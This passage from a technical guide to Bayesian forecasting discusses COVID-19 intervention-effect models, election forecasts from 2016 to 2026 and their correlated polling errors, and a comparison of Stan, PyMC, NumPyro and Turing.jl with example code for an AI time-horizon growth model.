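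Born, Dietrich and Müller (2021), in *The lockdown effect*, estimated what a lockdown would have done in Sweden by building a synthetic Sweden from other countries chosen to resemble it. They found that a nine-week lockdown would have reduced infections by 75% and deaths by 38%, with an effect that began only after three to four weeks. Swedes also reduced their movements considerably without an order, though less than they would have under one. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* applied three methods to American data and found that those without a comparison group tended to overestimate the effect of interventions, because people changed their behaviour at the same time.

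### Brauner's 41 countries

The direct way to separate the effects of two measures is to find places that used one without the other. Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, collected the dates of measures in 41 countries, 34 of them European, between January and May 2020. The average pair of measures has 504 country-days on which only one of the two was in force, and the pair with the fewest has 148.

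Their model extends the Imperial one and addresses several of the objections. It uses confirmed cases as well as deaths, gives the delays priors instead of fixed values, and lets the effect of every measure vary by country. It also adds random noise to transmission, which can account for some of the variation that the recorded measures don't explain. Sharma and colleagues had compared eight models, including one without noise taken from Flaxman and colleagues, and found that those with such noise gave more robust estimates and better predictions for countries left out of the fit.

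The table gives the effects Brauner and colleagues estimated. They refitted the model under 206 variations of its assumptions and data, and classified each median effect as small (below 17.5%), moderate or large (above 35%). The last column shows how often an effect fell into its most common category.

| Measure | Reduction in R (95% prediction interval) | Category across the 206 variations |
|---|---|---|
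| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people | 23% (0 to 40%) | Moderate in 81% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 people | 34% (12 to 52%) | Moderate in 66% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% (17 to 60%) | Large in 99% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed | 18% (−8 to 40%) | Moderate in 58% |
| Most nonessential businesses closed | 27% (−3 to 49%) | Moderate in 98% |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% (16 to 54%) | Large in 96% |
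| Stay-at-home order, on top of the rest | 13% (−5 to 31%) | Small in 96% |

A 13% effect seems to contradict the 81% for lockdown, but the two figures measure different things. Flaxman's lockdown effect includes measures that Brauner and colleagues count separately. Multiplying the strictest measures in the table gives

0.62 × 0.73 × 0.58 × 0.87 ≈ 0.23,

a total reduction of 77%, close to the 82% that Flaxman and colleagues found for all measures together. The two models agree on the sum and differ over how to divide it. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 in Europe*, which used a different kind of regression, supports Brauner's division. It linked closing schools, banning mass gatherings and closing some businesses with fewer infections, but found no additional effect of stay-at-home orders.

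Even data from 41 countries could not separate some effects. Most countries closed schools and universities almost simultaneously, so the study reports only their joint effect. It also can't separate the effect of preventing infections in classrooms from the effect of alarming parents by closing schools. Countries nearly always added stay-at-home orders to every other measure, so these data can't show what an order would achieve alone.

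The 206 variations are also less reassuring than they may seem, because 125 change the assumed delays, 42 leave out countries, and only three change the structure of the model. Brauner and colleagues recognise that pooling all the tests can hide sensitivity to one assumption, and show the results by category. They also dropped recorded measures one at a time to imitate an unrecorded influence. This is a more demanding check than Flaxman's randomly timed one because the dropped measures have realistic dates. Their conclusions held up, though they say this can't provide certainty.

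Members of both teams later studied Europe's second wave together. In *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19*, they estimated that night-time curfews reduced transmission by 13% (6 to 20%) and checked their results under 86 sets of conditions.

### Renewal models as forecasting tools

Forecasting how many people will be in hospital in two weeks doesn't require knowing why R changed. EpiNow2, an R package that Sam Abbott, Sebastian Funk and colleagues built on Stan, keeps the renewal equation and the reporting delays but replaces the list of measures with an R that varies smoothly over time. PyRenew, a Python library from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), provides similar components in NumPyro.

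*Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) describes a recent model of this type. Infections lead to reported cases and hospital admissions after separate delays. The logarithm of R follows a Gaussian process with a mean of zero, so far enough ahead the central forecast for R returns to 1 and infections level off, whatever they were doing before.

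The New Zealand model assumes that a constant share of infections becomes reported cases. Case counts alone can't identify that share, because half as many infections with twice the reporting would produce the same number of cases. Getting a constant share wrong hardly affects R, which depends on the ratio of today's infections to earlier ones, but a change in the share does. If the share doubled over four weeks and each infection took five days to cause the next, R would appear about 13% too high.

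Accounting for reporting patterns can improve a model's forecasts even when it has little effect on the estimate of R. *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* (2025) fitted two versions of a model to New Zealand's daily COVID-19 cases from 2024, one with an adjustment for the day of the week and one without. Their estimates of R were similar, but the unadjusted version's four-week forecasts had a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) 1.53 times as high. CRPS measures how far a forecast distribution is from the outcome, and lower is better.

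Forecast hubs compare models more strictly, because teams submit their predictions before the outcomes are known. Nikos Bosse and colleagues submitted forecasts from a renewal model and from a crowd of people to the German and Polish hub, and published the comparison in 2022. For cases two weeks ahead, the crowd's error was lower than the renewal model's and 11% lower than that of an ensemble of the hub's other models. For deaths, the crowd's error was 26% higher than the ensemble's. Models may do better on deaths because deaths follow from infections that have already happened.

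The CDC's COVID-19 hub includes both renewal models and purely statistical ones. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes one of each. CEPH-Rtrend_covid estimates R from hospital admissions by Bayesian sampling and projects it forward with the renewal equation, while CMU-TimeSeries extrapolates the latest admissions from 21 days of data, without an epidemiological model.

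More recent work puts the renewal equation inside a neural network. *EPI-SST* (2026) reports a lower average error than every competing method on four surveillance datasets, by up to 14.2% against the best of them. At four to six steps ahead, its CRPS was 8–43% better than that of the best probabilistic competitor. Reversing the order of the network's predicted R values made CRPS 14.3% worse, so the predictions do depend on the path of R. The developers ran these tests themselves on past data, and the results don't show how the method would perform in a live forecasting hub.

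### Causes that grow together

The same problem affects any trend with several growing causes. Suppose crop yields depend on fertiliser F and irrigated area W:

log yield = a + β₁ log F + β₂ log W.

If fertiliser use grows 4% a year, irrigation 2% and yields 2%, we can learn from the data only that 4β₁ + 2β₂ = 2. Many pairs of values satisfy this equation, including the three below, and they all fit the past data equally well.

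| Effect of fertiliser (β₁) | Effect of irrigation (β₂) | Yield growth if both continue | Yield growth if fertiliser stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2% | 1% |
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 2% |

Twenty more years of the same growth would narrow the estimate of the total but not of its parts. Leave-one-out scores and posterior predictive checks would also be the same for all three rows, because they only test the combination that has already occurred. The forecasts diverge when the trend in one cause changes, which is usually when people most want a forecast.

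A modeller can find the problem before then by checking the posterior correlation between the two effects, or by swapping their priors and refitting, as in the school-closure example. Solving it requires variation between places, such as regions where irrigation grew but fertiliser use did not. Partial pooling can then help separate the effects, provided those regions don't also differ in unrecorded ways that affect yields. Without such regions, the best available forecast of yield growth if fertiliser use stops growing is a range from 0% to 2%, or wider if the effects could be negative.

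## Correlated error and calibration: Bayesian election forecasts, 2016 to 2024

Election polls have a version of the identifiability problem that divided the epidemiologists. Polls measure voters' intentions plus any error the pollsters share, and no number of polls can separate the two. The vote count does separate them, so election forecasters' models can be publicly tested against the result, whereas nobody could test the estimate of three million deaths averted in this way.

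### What a poll model contains

Many Bayesian election models follow Drew Linzer's *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States* (2013). His forecasts started out as good as a historical model and improved as state polls arrived. Pollsters don't survey every state every day, so the model uses trends common to all states to fill the gaps, as *How it works* explains on Linzer's website, Votamatic. Pierre Kremp rewrote the model in Stan for the 2016 election. His forecast page, pakremp (2016), lists 1,268 polls and several additions to Linzer's model, including national polls and polling errors that are correlated between states.

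Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020), in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, describe the Stan model they built for The Economist. Suppose that poll i, taken in state s on day t, finds yᵢ supporters of the Democrat among nᵢ people who back either main candidate. Then

yᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, θᵢ)

logit(θᵢ) = μ_{s,t} + αᵢ + ζᵢ + ξ_s,

where logit means the logarithm of the odds. The four terms are:

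- μ_{s,t}, opinion in the state on that day. It follows a random walk, so each day's value is the previous day's plus a small random change, and similar states tend to move together.
- αᵢ, the poll's known habits, such as its pollster's usual lean, whether it used telephone or online interviews, and whether it adjusted for party.
- ζᵢ, the extra error of that one poll.
- ξ_s, the error shared by all polls of the state, which is also correlated between states.

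The prior for opinion on election day comes from "fundamentals" such as income growth, presidential approval and the previous result. The random walk connects that day to the latest polls. Early in the campaign, opinion has a lot of time to change, so the fundamentals have a large influence on the forecast. As election day approaches, the polls gradually come to matter more than the fundamentals.

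Another ten polls average out the errors ζ but say almost nothing about ξ, so modellers have to take its size from past elections.

### Why correlation between states matters

Houshmand Shirani-Mehr and colleagues measured poll errors in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (2018), using 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level races. The typical error on a candidate's share was 3.5 points, about twice what most reported margins of error imply, because those margins account only for sampling error. In an average race, the polls shared an error of about 2 points in the same direction. For a poll of 800 people, sampling alone gives a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Averaging ten such polls reduces that to 0.6 points but does not reduce the shared error.

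Polls in different states often err in the same direction too. Suppose a candidate leads by 2 points in each of five states and needs to carry only one of them to win the election. If the error in each lead has a standard deviation of 4 points, the candidate has a 69% chance of winning each state. The opponent has a 31% chance in each and must win all five, which has a probability of 0.31⁵, or about 0.3%, if the errors are independent.

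| Errors in the five states | Candidate's chance of winning the election |
|---|---|
| Independent | 99.7% |
| Correlation of 0.75 | 88% |
| Identical | 69% |

The polls and leads are the same in every row. Chernov, Elenev and Song (2024) simulated the 2024 election and found that ignoring the correlations could bias a candidate's win probability by nearly 20 percentage points.

### The record

The table shows the final chance that each forecaster gave the Democratic candidate, the electoral votes forecast for that candidate, and the electoral votes of the states the candidate won. A candidate needs 270 to win.

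| Year and forecaster | Fitted in Stan? | Democrat's chance | Forecast votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, FiveThirtyEight (Nate Silver) | No, other simulation | 71% | 302 | 232 |
| 2016, Princeton Election Consortium | No, calculated from state polls | over 99% | 323 | 232 |
| 2020, FiveThirtyEight (Silver) | No, other simulation | 89% | 348 | 306 |
| 2020, The Economist | Yes | 97% | 356 | 306 |
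| 2024, FiveThirtyEight (Elliott Morris) | Probably | 50% | 270 | 226 |
| 2024, Silver Bulletin (Silver) | No, other simulation | 50% | about 270 | 226 |
| 2024, The Economist | Yes | 56% | 276 | 226 |

In 2016 the FiveThirtyEight and Princeton forecasts of the national vote were nearly the same. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculate that the two forecasts overestimated Hillary Clinton's share of the two-party vote by 0.8 and 0.9 points. But FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 29% chance of winning, while Princeton gave him less than 1%. Most of that gap came from how much shared polling error each forecast allowed for. Sam Wang, who ran the Princeton forecast, acknowledged after the election that he had set this error several times too low.

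The Economist's model wouldn't have predicted Trump's victory either. When Heidemanns and colleagues fitted it to the 2016 polls, it overestimated Clinton's support in key midwestern states, where polls had not adjusted properly for people who didn't respond. They argue that the model's several error terms would have kept its forecast from being overconfident.

The 2024 forecasts gave the candidates nearly even odds, but they did not predict a very close result. Silver and Morris both warned that an ordinary polling error could produce a decisive win, as Gelman recalls in *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025). Trump won all seven battleground states. If those states had been exactly tied with independent errors, the chance of one candidate sweeping them would have been 1 in 64. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, it would have been 46%.

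### The argument over FiveThirtyEight's correlations in 2020

In October 2020 Gelman examined FiveThirtyEight's published election simulations. Trump's vote shares in Mississippi and Washington state had a correlation of about −0.4, so he tended to do worse in one when he did better in the other. In simulations where he won New Jersey, a safe Democratic state, he won Alaska only 58% of the time. If Trump did carry New Jersey, he would almost certainly be winning in a landslide that included Alaska.

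Gelman suspected that FiveThirtyEight had widened its uncertainty by adding large errors to each state separately. Such errors make surprises more common in single states but largely cancel across the country, so a model can have fat tails in every state and still have thin tails nationally. Suppose ten equal states each have an error with a standard deviation of 4 points. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, their average has a standard deviation of 3.6 points and is off by more than 4 points in a given direction 13% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is 2.4 points and the chance of such a miss is 5%.

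For The Economist's model, Heidemanns and colleagues estimated correlations between states from past results and state characteristics, set the negative ones to zero by hand, and then added a constant to all of them. Silver thought the model was overconfident, and Gelman himself found a calibration problem in it. The published paper, *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the US Presidential Election* (Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris, 2020), links to his post about the problem. Biden's win in 2020 didn't settle the argument, because FiveThirtyEight and The Economist had both favoured him heavily. According to Grimmer and colleagues, FiveThirtyEight overestimated his vote share by 1.75 points and The Economist by 2.1. Princeton's forecast, the most overconfident in 2016, missed by only 0.35.

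### Biden's toss-up in July 2024

By 2024 Silver had left FiveThirtyEight and Morris had built a new model there. In mid-July his model gave each party a 50% chance of winning, while The Economist gave the Republicans 75%, according to Gelman's *My comments on Nate Silver's comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast* (2024). Silver complained, as quoted in FlowingData's *Nate Silver critiques the new 538 forecast model* (2024), that Biden had gained in the forecast over several weeks while FiveThirtyEight's own polling average moved 2 points towards Trump.

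A toss-up forecast was defensible in itself. Suppose the fundamentals put Biden 2 points ahead, with a standard deviation of 6, while the polls put him 2 points behind. If the standard deviations are 4 points for shared polling error and 5 for drift in opinion before November, the standard deviation of the result around the polls is √(4² + 5²) = 6.4. Combining the two sources by precision gives the polls 47% of the weight, and the forecast is almost exactly level. With no time left for drift, the polls would get 69% and Biden would be 0.8 points behind.

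Biden's gain is harder to defend. In this example, a 2-point move in the polls towards Trump should lower Biden's forecast by about 0.9 points. Unless the fundamentals improved by 1.8 points to offset that, some part of the program was not working as its builders intended.

Forecasters have to judge how far opinion could still move before election day. Gelman notes in *What's gonna happen between now and November 5* (2024) that the polls moved by about 3 points over the last 70 days of the 1988 campaign and by about 9 in 1976. Recent campaigns have been much steadier, but that may not continue.

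Biden left the race on 21 July. FiveThirtyEight took the forecast down and returned in late August with a revised model for Kamala Harris, so the July version was never tested against an election result. According to *Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections* (2024), Biden withdrew four days after the deadline for a journal's special issue, whose academic contributors had also built their models around an incumbent running again.

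A Bayesian forecast can be checked for coherence before the election result is known, because nobody should be able to predict which way it will move on average. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) calls such a forecast a martingale. A coherent forecast of 90% can therefore later fall to 10% in at most (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or 11%, of cases. A forecaster whose probabilities swing that far in most campaigns is underestimating how much opinion moves.

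### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. By early December they held 56 Senate seats and 260 of the 435 House seats, with two runoffs to come, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Morris (2026) compares the final forecasts, including those of his new site, FiftyPlusOne, in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*.

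| Forecaster | Chance Democrats win the House | Chance Democrats win the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket (a betting market) | 94.5% | 76% |
| The Economist | 92–93% | about 50% |

All of the forecasts favoured the House winner, but the size of the win was a surprise. FiftyPlusOne's median forecast was about 240 House seats and 53 Senate seats, judging by Morris (2026), *Democrats win U.S. House, Senate in biggest incumbent-party defeat since Watergate*.

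The polls had the same problem. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) lists 27 races for senator or governor, and polls understated the Democrat's margin in 26 of them. The average understatement across all 27 was about 4 points. If the errors had been independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of such a lopsided result would be about one in 2.4 million. In the national House vote, polls showed Democrats ahead by nearly 9 points, and they won by nearly 14.

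Polls overstated the Democrat's support in 2016, 2020 and 2024. Shifting the 2026 polls towards the Republicans to correct for this would have made their error worse. Pew thinks it is too early to explain the 2026 error, though it asks whether pollsters' adjustments allowed enough for differences between the 2024 and 2026 electorates. A prior for shared error centred on zero, with a realistic width, suits this record better than a correction based on the last few elections.

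Morris ranked the forecasts by Brier score (squared error, so lower is better). FiftyPlusOne scored 0.0003 for the House and The Economist scored 0.005. But when the favourite wins, the forecaster most confident in that favourite gets the best Brier score. Morris writes that perfectly calibrated forecasts would score 0, which is true only if they are also certain. A calibrated forecaster who gives 80% chances scores 0.16 on average.

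Scoring forecasts on the margin can reverse such a ranking. Suppose two forecasters both expected Democrats to lead the House vote by 9 points, when they needed a lead of about 4 points to win half the seats, according to *US midterms 2026* (Fisher, 2026). The first forecaster assumed an error of 2.4 points and gave the Democrats a 98% chance. The second assumed 3.6 points and gave them 92%. The first has the better Brier score, but the second gave nearly twice as much probability density to the margin that occurred.

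Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, reports that the newspaper scored predictions for individual races and ranked his site first over the whole campaign, though prediction markets were ahead in the final days. The comparison covers more than one event, but the races share one polling error, and FiftyPlusOne was more optimistic about the Democrats than the markets were in a year when almost every surprise favoured the party.

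### How long it takes to rank forecasters

Grimmer and colleagues argue that nobody can yet say which presidential forecasters are good. They compare a hypothetical forecaster who calls 75% of elections correctly, which was FiveThirtyEight's record over four elections, with a pundit who flips a coin. The forecaster would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead of the pundit. Better forecasters are even harder to tell apart. It would take 2,588 years to distinguish a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives the winner an 89% chance from a rival who gives 85%.

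Results from 50 states and the District of Columbia don't help much. If forecasts are equally accurate in N units in each of T elections, and their successes have correlation ρ within an election, the variance of the measured accuracy is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T,

where σ² is the variance of a single success or failure. More units shrink the first term but never the second. With ρ = 0.2, 51 states carry as much information as 4.6 independent ones, and counting every county in the country couldn't raise that above 5.

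Grimmer and colleagues also simulated thousands of years of elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, which made that model correct by construction. It took 84 years of simulated elections to distinguish the model from The Economist's forecast when they were scored on state results, and more than 4,000 years when they were scored on the absolute error in electoral votes.

Gelman replied in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) that the comparison with a coin flip discards most of the evidence because it counts only who won. Forecasters predict margins, so correctly forecasting Ronald Reagan's landslide in 1984 is stronger evidence of a model's skill than one correct call. Morris, in the same exchange, suggested grading forecasts on vote share against a smarter pundit who assumes that each state will vote roughly as it did last time. The economist Rajiv Sethi proposed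 judging a model by the profits of a virtual trader who bets on its probabilities in a prediction market. Grimmer and colleagues answered that it would take even longer to show that a model beats a better-informed pundit.

The following calculation shows that each side is right about a different comparison. Suppose the forecast lead is 4 points in every election and the true error has a standard deviation of 4 points. The table gives the number of elections needed, on average, for the results to favour a forecaster who knows this standard deviation by 20 to 1 over a rival who assumes a smaller one.

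| Rival's assumed error | Scored on the margin | Scored on who won |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 elections | 17 elections |
| 3.5 points | 153 elections | about 690 elections |

Comparing forecasts with actual vote margins can expose a badly overconfident forecaster within 16 years, but it can't separate two sensible forecasters in any useful time. Gelman agrees that it is essentially impossible to choose between reasonable forecasts on accuracy alone. He adds that modellers can reject some forecasts before any votes are counted, as he tried to do with the correlations in 2020.

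A single correct forecast is therefore weak evidence for a model. ICPSR's *Proven forecasting model predicted Harris loss to Trump in US presidential race* describes a model based on presidential approval and state economies that gave Harris a 25% chance 100 days before the 2024 election. Trump's win was only 1.5 times as likely under that model as under a 50-50 forecast.

### Rare events in general

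Forecasts of rarer events are harder to check. If one forecaster gives a severe pandemic a 1% chance each year and another gives it 2%, and the second is right, it will take about 770 years on average for the evidence to favour the second by 20 to 1. The forecasters can find out sooner by also forecasting something that happens often and varies in size, such as the number of deaths in smaller outbreaks. This helps only if the same model produces both forecasts and the small events are informative about the large one.

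AI milestones, which happen once, have the same problem. METR's time horizons can be used in place of the vote margin, but their errors are correlated, as state polling errors are, so a forecaster who predicts ten horizons correctly has passed fewer than ten independent tests.

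## Choosing among Stan, PyMC, NumPyro and Turing.jl

A forecaster who tests a model against every new measurement has to refit it for years, and other people need to be able to check the code. Stan, PyMC, NumPyro and Turing.jl can all express the models from earlier sections that have a likelihood, and all four offer NUTS, so they should return the same posterior apart from random error. They differ more in which unusual models they accept and how often a new version breaks an old program.

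### The four languages at the end of 2026

| | Stan | PyMC | NumPyro | Turing.jl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2.40 (autumn 2026) | 6.4.0 (November 2026) | 0.19.0 (as of February 2026) | 0.49.0 (autumn 2026) |
| Form of a model | Separate program, run from R, Python, Julia or a command line | Python `with` block | Python function | Julia function marked `@model` |
| Gradients | Own C++ library | PyTensor, compiled with Numba by default | JAX | ForwardDiff by default, Mooncake for larger models |
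| Methods besides NUTS | Pathfinder, variational inference, Laplace approximation | Metropolis, variational inference | Gibbs steps, variational inference | Gibbs, Metropolis and particle samplers, variational inference |
| GPU | Some functions, through OpenCL | Through JAX-based samplers | Whole models | Limited |
| Discrete unknowns | Modeller sums over them | Metropolis steps alongside NUTS | Automatic summing | Gibbs or particle steps alongside NUTS |
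| Differential equations | Built-in solvers | SunODE package | JAX solvers | SciML packages |

The version numbers for Stan, PyMC and NumPyro come from their own documentation and release pages. The Turing.jl version number comes from the package list of SciML's *DiffEqBayes.jl*, a Julia package for fitting differential equations.

Turing.jl's particle samplers run many copies of the program and repeatedly replace those that fit the data badly with duplicates of the better ones. They need no gradient, so they can handle discrete unknowns. HMC can't handle them, but before March 2026 Turing.jl would run it on such models without warning. It now stops with an error (Turing.jl, 2026). Turing.jl has warned about divergences only since April 2026, so users may have missed divergences in earlier runs unless they looked for them.

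To compute leave-one-out scores, the program has to save the log-likelihood of every observation. Stan users code this in the generated quantities block. PyMC stopped saving it automatically in version 5, so users now call `pm.compute_log_likelihood`. Turing.jl provides `pointwise_logdensities`. The R package loo computes the scores for Stan. ArviZ, a Python library that reads results from several languages, computes them along with R-hat and effective sample sizes.

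### The growth-rate model in Stan and NumPyro

The Stan program from the first section goes in a file, here `growth.stan`. Its model block gives the prior and then the likelihood:

```
model {
  g ~ normal(1.75, 0.6);
  y ~ normal(g * t, 0.5);
}
```

A few lines of Python then run the whole program:

```
from cmdstanpy import CmdStanModel

t = [0.140, 0.238, 0.449, 0.747]
y = [1.01, 0.75, 1.83, 2.42]

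model = CmdStanModel(stan_file="growth.stan")
fit = model.sample(data={"N": 4, "t": t, "y": y}, seed=1)
print(fit.summary())
```

`CmdStanModel` translates the program into C++ and compiles it. `sample` attaches the four measurements and runs four chains.

In NumPyro the model is an ordinary Python function:

```
import jax
import jax.numpy as jnp
import numpyro
import numpyro.distributions as dist
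from numpyro.infer import MCMC, NUTS, Predictive

t = jnp.array([0.140, 0.238, 0.449, 0.747])
y = jnp.array([1.01, 0.75, 1.83, 2.42])

def growth(t, y=None):
    g = numpyro.sample("g", dist.Normal(1.75, 0.6))
    numpyro.sample("y", dist.Normal(g * t, 0.5), obs=y)

mcmc = MCMC(NUTS(growth), num_warmup=1000, num_samples=1000, num_chains=4)
mcmc.run(jax.random.PRNGKey(1), t, y)

predict = Predictive(growth, mcmc.get_samples())
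future = predict(jax.random.PRNGKey(2), jnp.array([0.95]))["y"]
```

The two `numpyro.sample` lines match the two lines of Stan's model block. The argument `obs=y` marks the second as a likelihood. If the caller leaves y out, the same line simulates horizons instead, so one function covers both forward Monte Carlo and conditioning. The last two lines simulate horizons this way, using posterior draws of g and the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The draws in `future` have a median of about six hours (2.6 doublings above one hour), as in the first section. `PRNGKey` sets the random seed, which JAX requires the user to pass explicitly.

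In PyMC, the same two statements go inside a `with pm.Model():` block, and `observed=y` replaces `obs=y`. Turing.jl's first line is `g ~ Normal(1.75, 0.6)`, almost the same as Stan's.

This model is also a good test of an installation because its posterior can be computed exactly. The posterior mean is 2.72 and the standard deviation is 0.40, so a run with an effective sample size of 400 should give a mean within about 0.04 of 2.72.

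### Forecasts that need none of the four

The growth-rate model doesn't need a sampler, because a spreadsheet can add the precisions, with one more row for each new measurement. Claude Opus 4.6 came 0.95 years after the start, and METR's corrected horizon for it, 11 hours 59 minutes, is 3.58 doublings above one hour. Adding this measurement moves the growth rate from 2.72 ± 0.40 to 3.11 ± 0.32 doublings a year, and the median date for a 167-hour horizon from November 2027 to July 2027. Using METR's figure for private tasks instead gives October 2027, so the choice between METR's two figures matters more here than the choice of software.

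A forecaster with two unknowns, such as the growth rate and the starting horizon, can multiply prior by likelihood on a grid. With 100 values of each, the grid has 10,000 cells. With six unknowns, it would have a trillion, and a sampler becomes the sensible choice well before that size.

Forward simulation is enough when no measurement informs the uncertain quantities, as with the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need. If a few measurements inform two or three of those quantities, weighting the simulated runs by likelihood works. Turing.jl's developers removed their importance sampler in March because it only drew from the prior, and they now point users to an example that reweights prior draws.

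### Why speed rankings disagree

A forecaster waits for effective draws, and

effective draws per second = effective draws per draw / (gradients per draw × seconds per gradient).

The language determines the last term and the sampler mostly determines the other two. Published comparisons often measure only one of them.

Simon Maskell compared gradient times at the 2024 Stan conference. According to *Stan's autodiff is 4x faster than JAX on CPU but 5x slower* (2024), a post on Gelman's blog, Stan was four times as fast as JAX when both ran on a CPU, but JAX on a GPU was five times as fast as Stan on a CPU. A fourfold advantage per gradient disappears if the sampler needs 63 steps for each draw and a rival needs only 15. Baudart, Burroni and colleagues (2021) built a compiler that turns Stan programs into NumPyro ones, and found that the NumPyro versions gave equivalent results and ran 2.3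 times as fast as Stan. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the first is for a single gradient and the second is for inference, and neither predicts the speed of a particular forecasting model.

Comparisons also depend on how the programs are written. *It's so hard to compare the efficiency of MCMC samplers* (2021) reports that a reader of the Stan code behind one published comparison found loops in place of matrix multiplication, repeated calculations and missing constraints. A shared set of tested models reduces this problem. posteriordb 1.1, released in September 2026, has 120 Stan models and 57 sets of reference draws for checking accuracy, and adds 73 PyMC versions. The release also corrected or aligned several models, including item response models and one of COVID-19, so some earlier timings may have compared slightly different models.

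The speed ranking depends on model size because compilation adds a fixed delay. STA 663's *MCMC*, slides from a spring 2026 course, compares the four samplers available to PyMC users. The two that use JAX take longer to compile, which can take up most of a small model's run time, but they tend to be faster on large models or with a GPU. Stan also compiles slowly, though *compare stan pymc3 edward hello world* (2017) explains that attaching new data afterwards is fast. JAX recompiles when the size of the data changes, so adding a fifth time horizon triggers a new compilation in NumPyro but not in Stan. *Stanli*, an interpreter for Stan programs, could remove Stan's compilation delay.

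The newest samplers make the ranking even harder to predict. Nutpie rescales the parameters during warm-up to suit the posterior, and one user reports in the comments on *Nutpie* (2026) that switching heavy, long-running models to it brought large gains. In *Models where Stan outperforms Nutpie/Walnuts*, another user reports that Stan's own sampler converged on models with several hundred thousand parameters and over a gigabyte of compressed data, while the newer samplers did not. Both reports are anecdotes, but the second is plausible because, according to the *Nutpie* post, nobody understands how to choose the best fixed rescaling when the curvature of the posterior varies, as it does in a funnel.

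Forecasters can choose the sampler separately from the language. Nutpie accepts both PyMC and Stan models, and *7 1/2 Schools* announces Walnutpie, an early-stage sampler that also accepts NumPyro models.

### Matching the tool to the model

For a regression on a few dozen points, run time hardly matters and a formula package saves the most work. The R package brms writes and runs Stan code, and Bambi does the same for PyMC. In both, the formula `y ~ t + (t | company)` gives each company its own starting level and growth rate, with partial pooling. In brms, `y | se(s)` gives each measurement a known standard error `s`. The forecaster should still set the priors, because the defaults don't reflect knowledge of the subject.

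An item response model has far more data, about 47,400 passes and failures from 26 AI models making eight attempts at each of 228 tasks. The *Stan Optimization Cheatsheet* recommends replacing repeated trials that share one success probability with a single count, which reduces the data to about 5,900 counts without changing the posterior. Since attempts at the same task are correlated, a beta-binomial distribution, which has one extra parameter for the correlation, would suit the counts better than a binomial. Stan on an ordinary CPU is probably sufficient for a model of this size.

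Stan 2.39 (2026) added another shortcut, an embedded Laplace approximation for models in which most of the unknowns have a joint normal prior. It approximates the integral over those unknowns, so NUTS samples only the few parameters that control them. If all AI models share one slope, the abilities and difficulties can have normal priors, and NUTS no longer has to sample about 250 of them. This also removes the funnel between their spread and their individual values. The gain would be smaller for Moss's model, because NUTS would still have to sample each task's discrimination. Stan's developers don't guarantee that the approximation works well for every likelihood, so a modeller should compare it with a full NUTS run on a subset of the tasks.

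Models of systems with feedback, such as epidemics or economies that reinvest their output, are often written as differential equations. Every gradient requires solving these equations, so a fast solver matters most. Stan has several solvers built in. PyMC's developers recommend SunODE, which they describe as much faster than PyMC's own solver, and NumPyro's *Releases* includes a worked predator-prey example. Turing.jl has the widest choice, because SciML, the Julia project for scientific computing, also covers equations with random noise, delays or algebraic constraints. DiffEqBayes.jl can fit a differential-equation model with Stan, Turing.jl or a third engine, so users can check one against another.

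None of the four languages suits a simulator with no usable likelihood. Approximate Bayesian computation or neural inference is a better choice. The one exception is that a particle sampler in Turing.jl can fit the simulator if it is simple enough to rewrite with each random event as its own statement and the measurements have a likelihood given those events.

### Rerunning and auditing a forecast

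Updating to PyMC 6.0, released in May 2026, can change a published forecast. PyMC now uses nutpie by default if the user has installed it, so the same script may run different samplers on two computers. Nutpie tunes for 400 steps and PyMC's own sampler for 1,000. The default summary interval also changed, from the narrowest range containing 94% of the posterior to the middle 89%. In the growth-rate model, the new interval alone would move the late end of the date range for reaching a 167-hour horizon about two and a half months earlier.

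Stan changes more slowly, but new versions can still break old programs. Stan 2.38 (2026) reserved the word `jacobian`, so a program with a variable of that name no longer compiles. The same random seed can also give different results in different versions, because the developers replaced the random number generator, according to Stan's *New release candidates*. NumPyro's developers warn users to expect bugs and changes to its interface.

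Turing.jl changes the fastest of the four. It went from version 0.42 to 0.49 in less than a year, and under Julia's numbering convention each of those steps can break existing code. In a talk description for JuliaCon (2025), its developers estimated that they had thousands of users and said that a small team was working towards a stable version 1.0. Forecasters using any of these languages should publish the package versions, data and posterior draws along with the program, so that others can check whether their posteriors match within sampling error.

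PyMC is the easiest to learn for someone who already knows Python. NumPyro also requires learning JAX's rules, such as explicit random seeds, and Turing.jl is convenient mainly for people who use Julia. Stan is a new language, but a small one. For a forecast that others are likely to dispute, Stan is the best default, because a reader can find every prior and every assumption about the data in one file without knowing Python or R. Soltesz and colleagues, for example, based their critique of the Imperial College model on its published Stan code.
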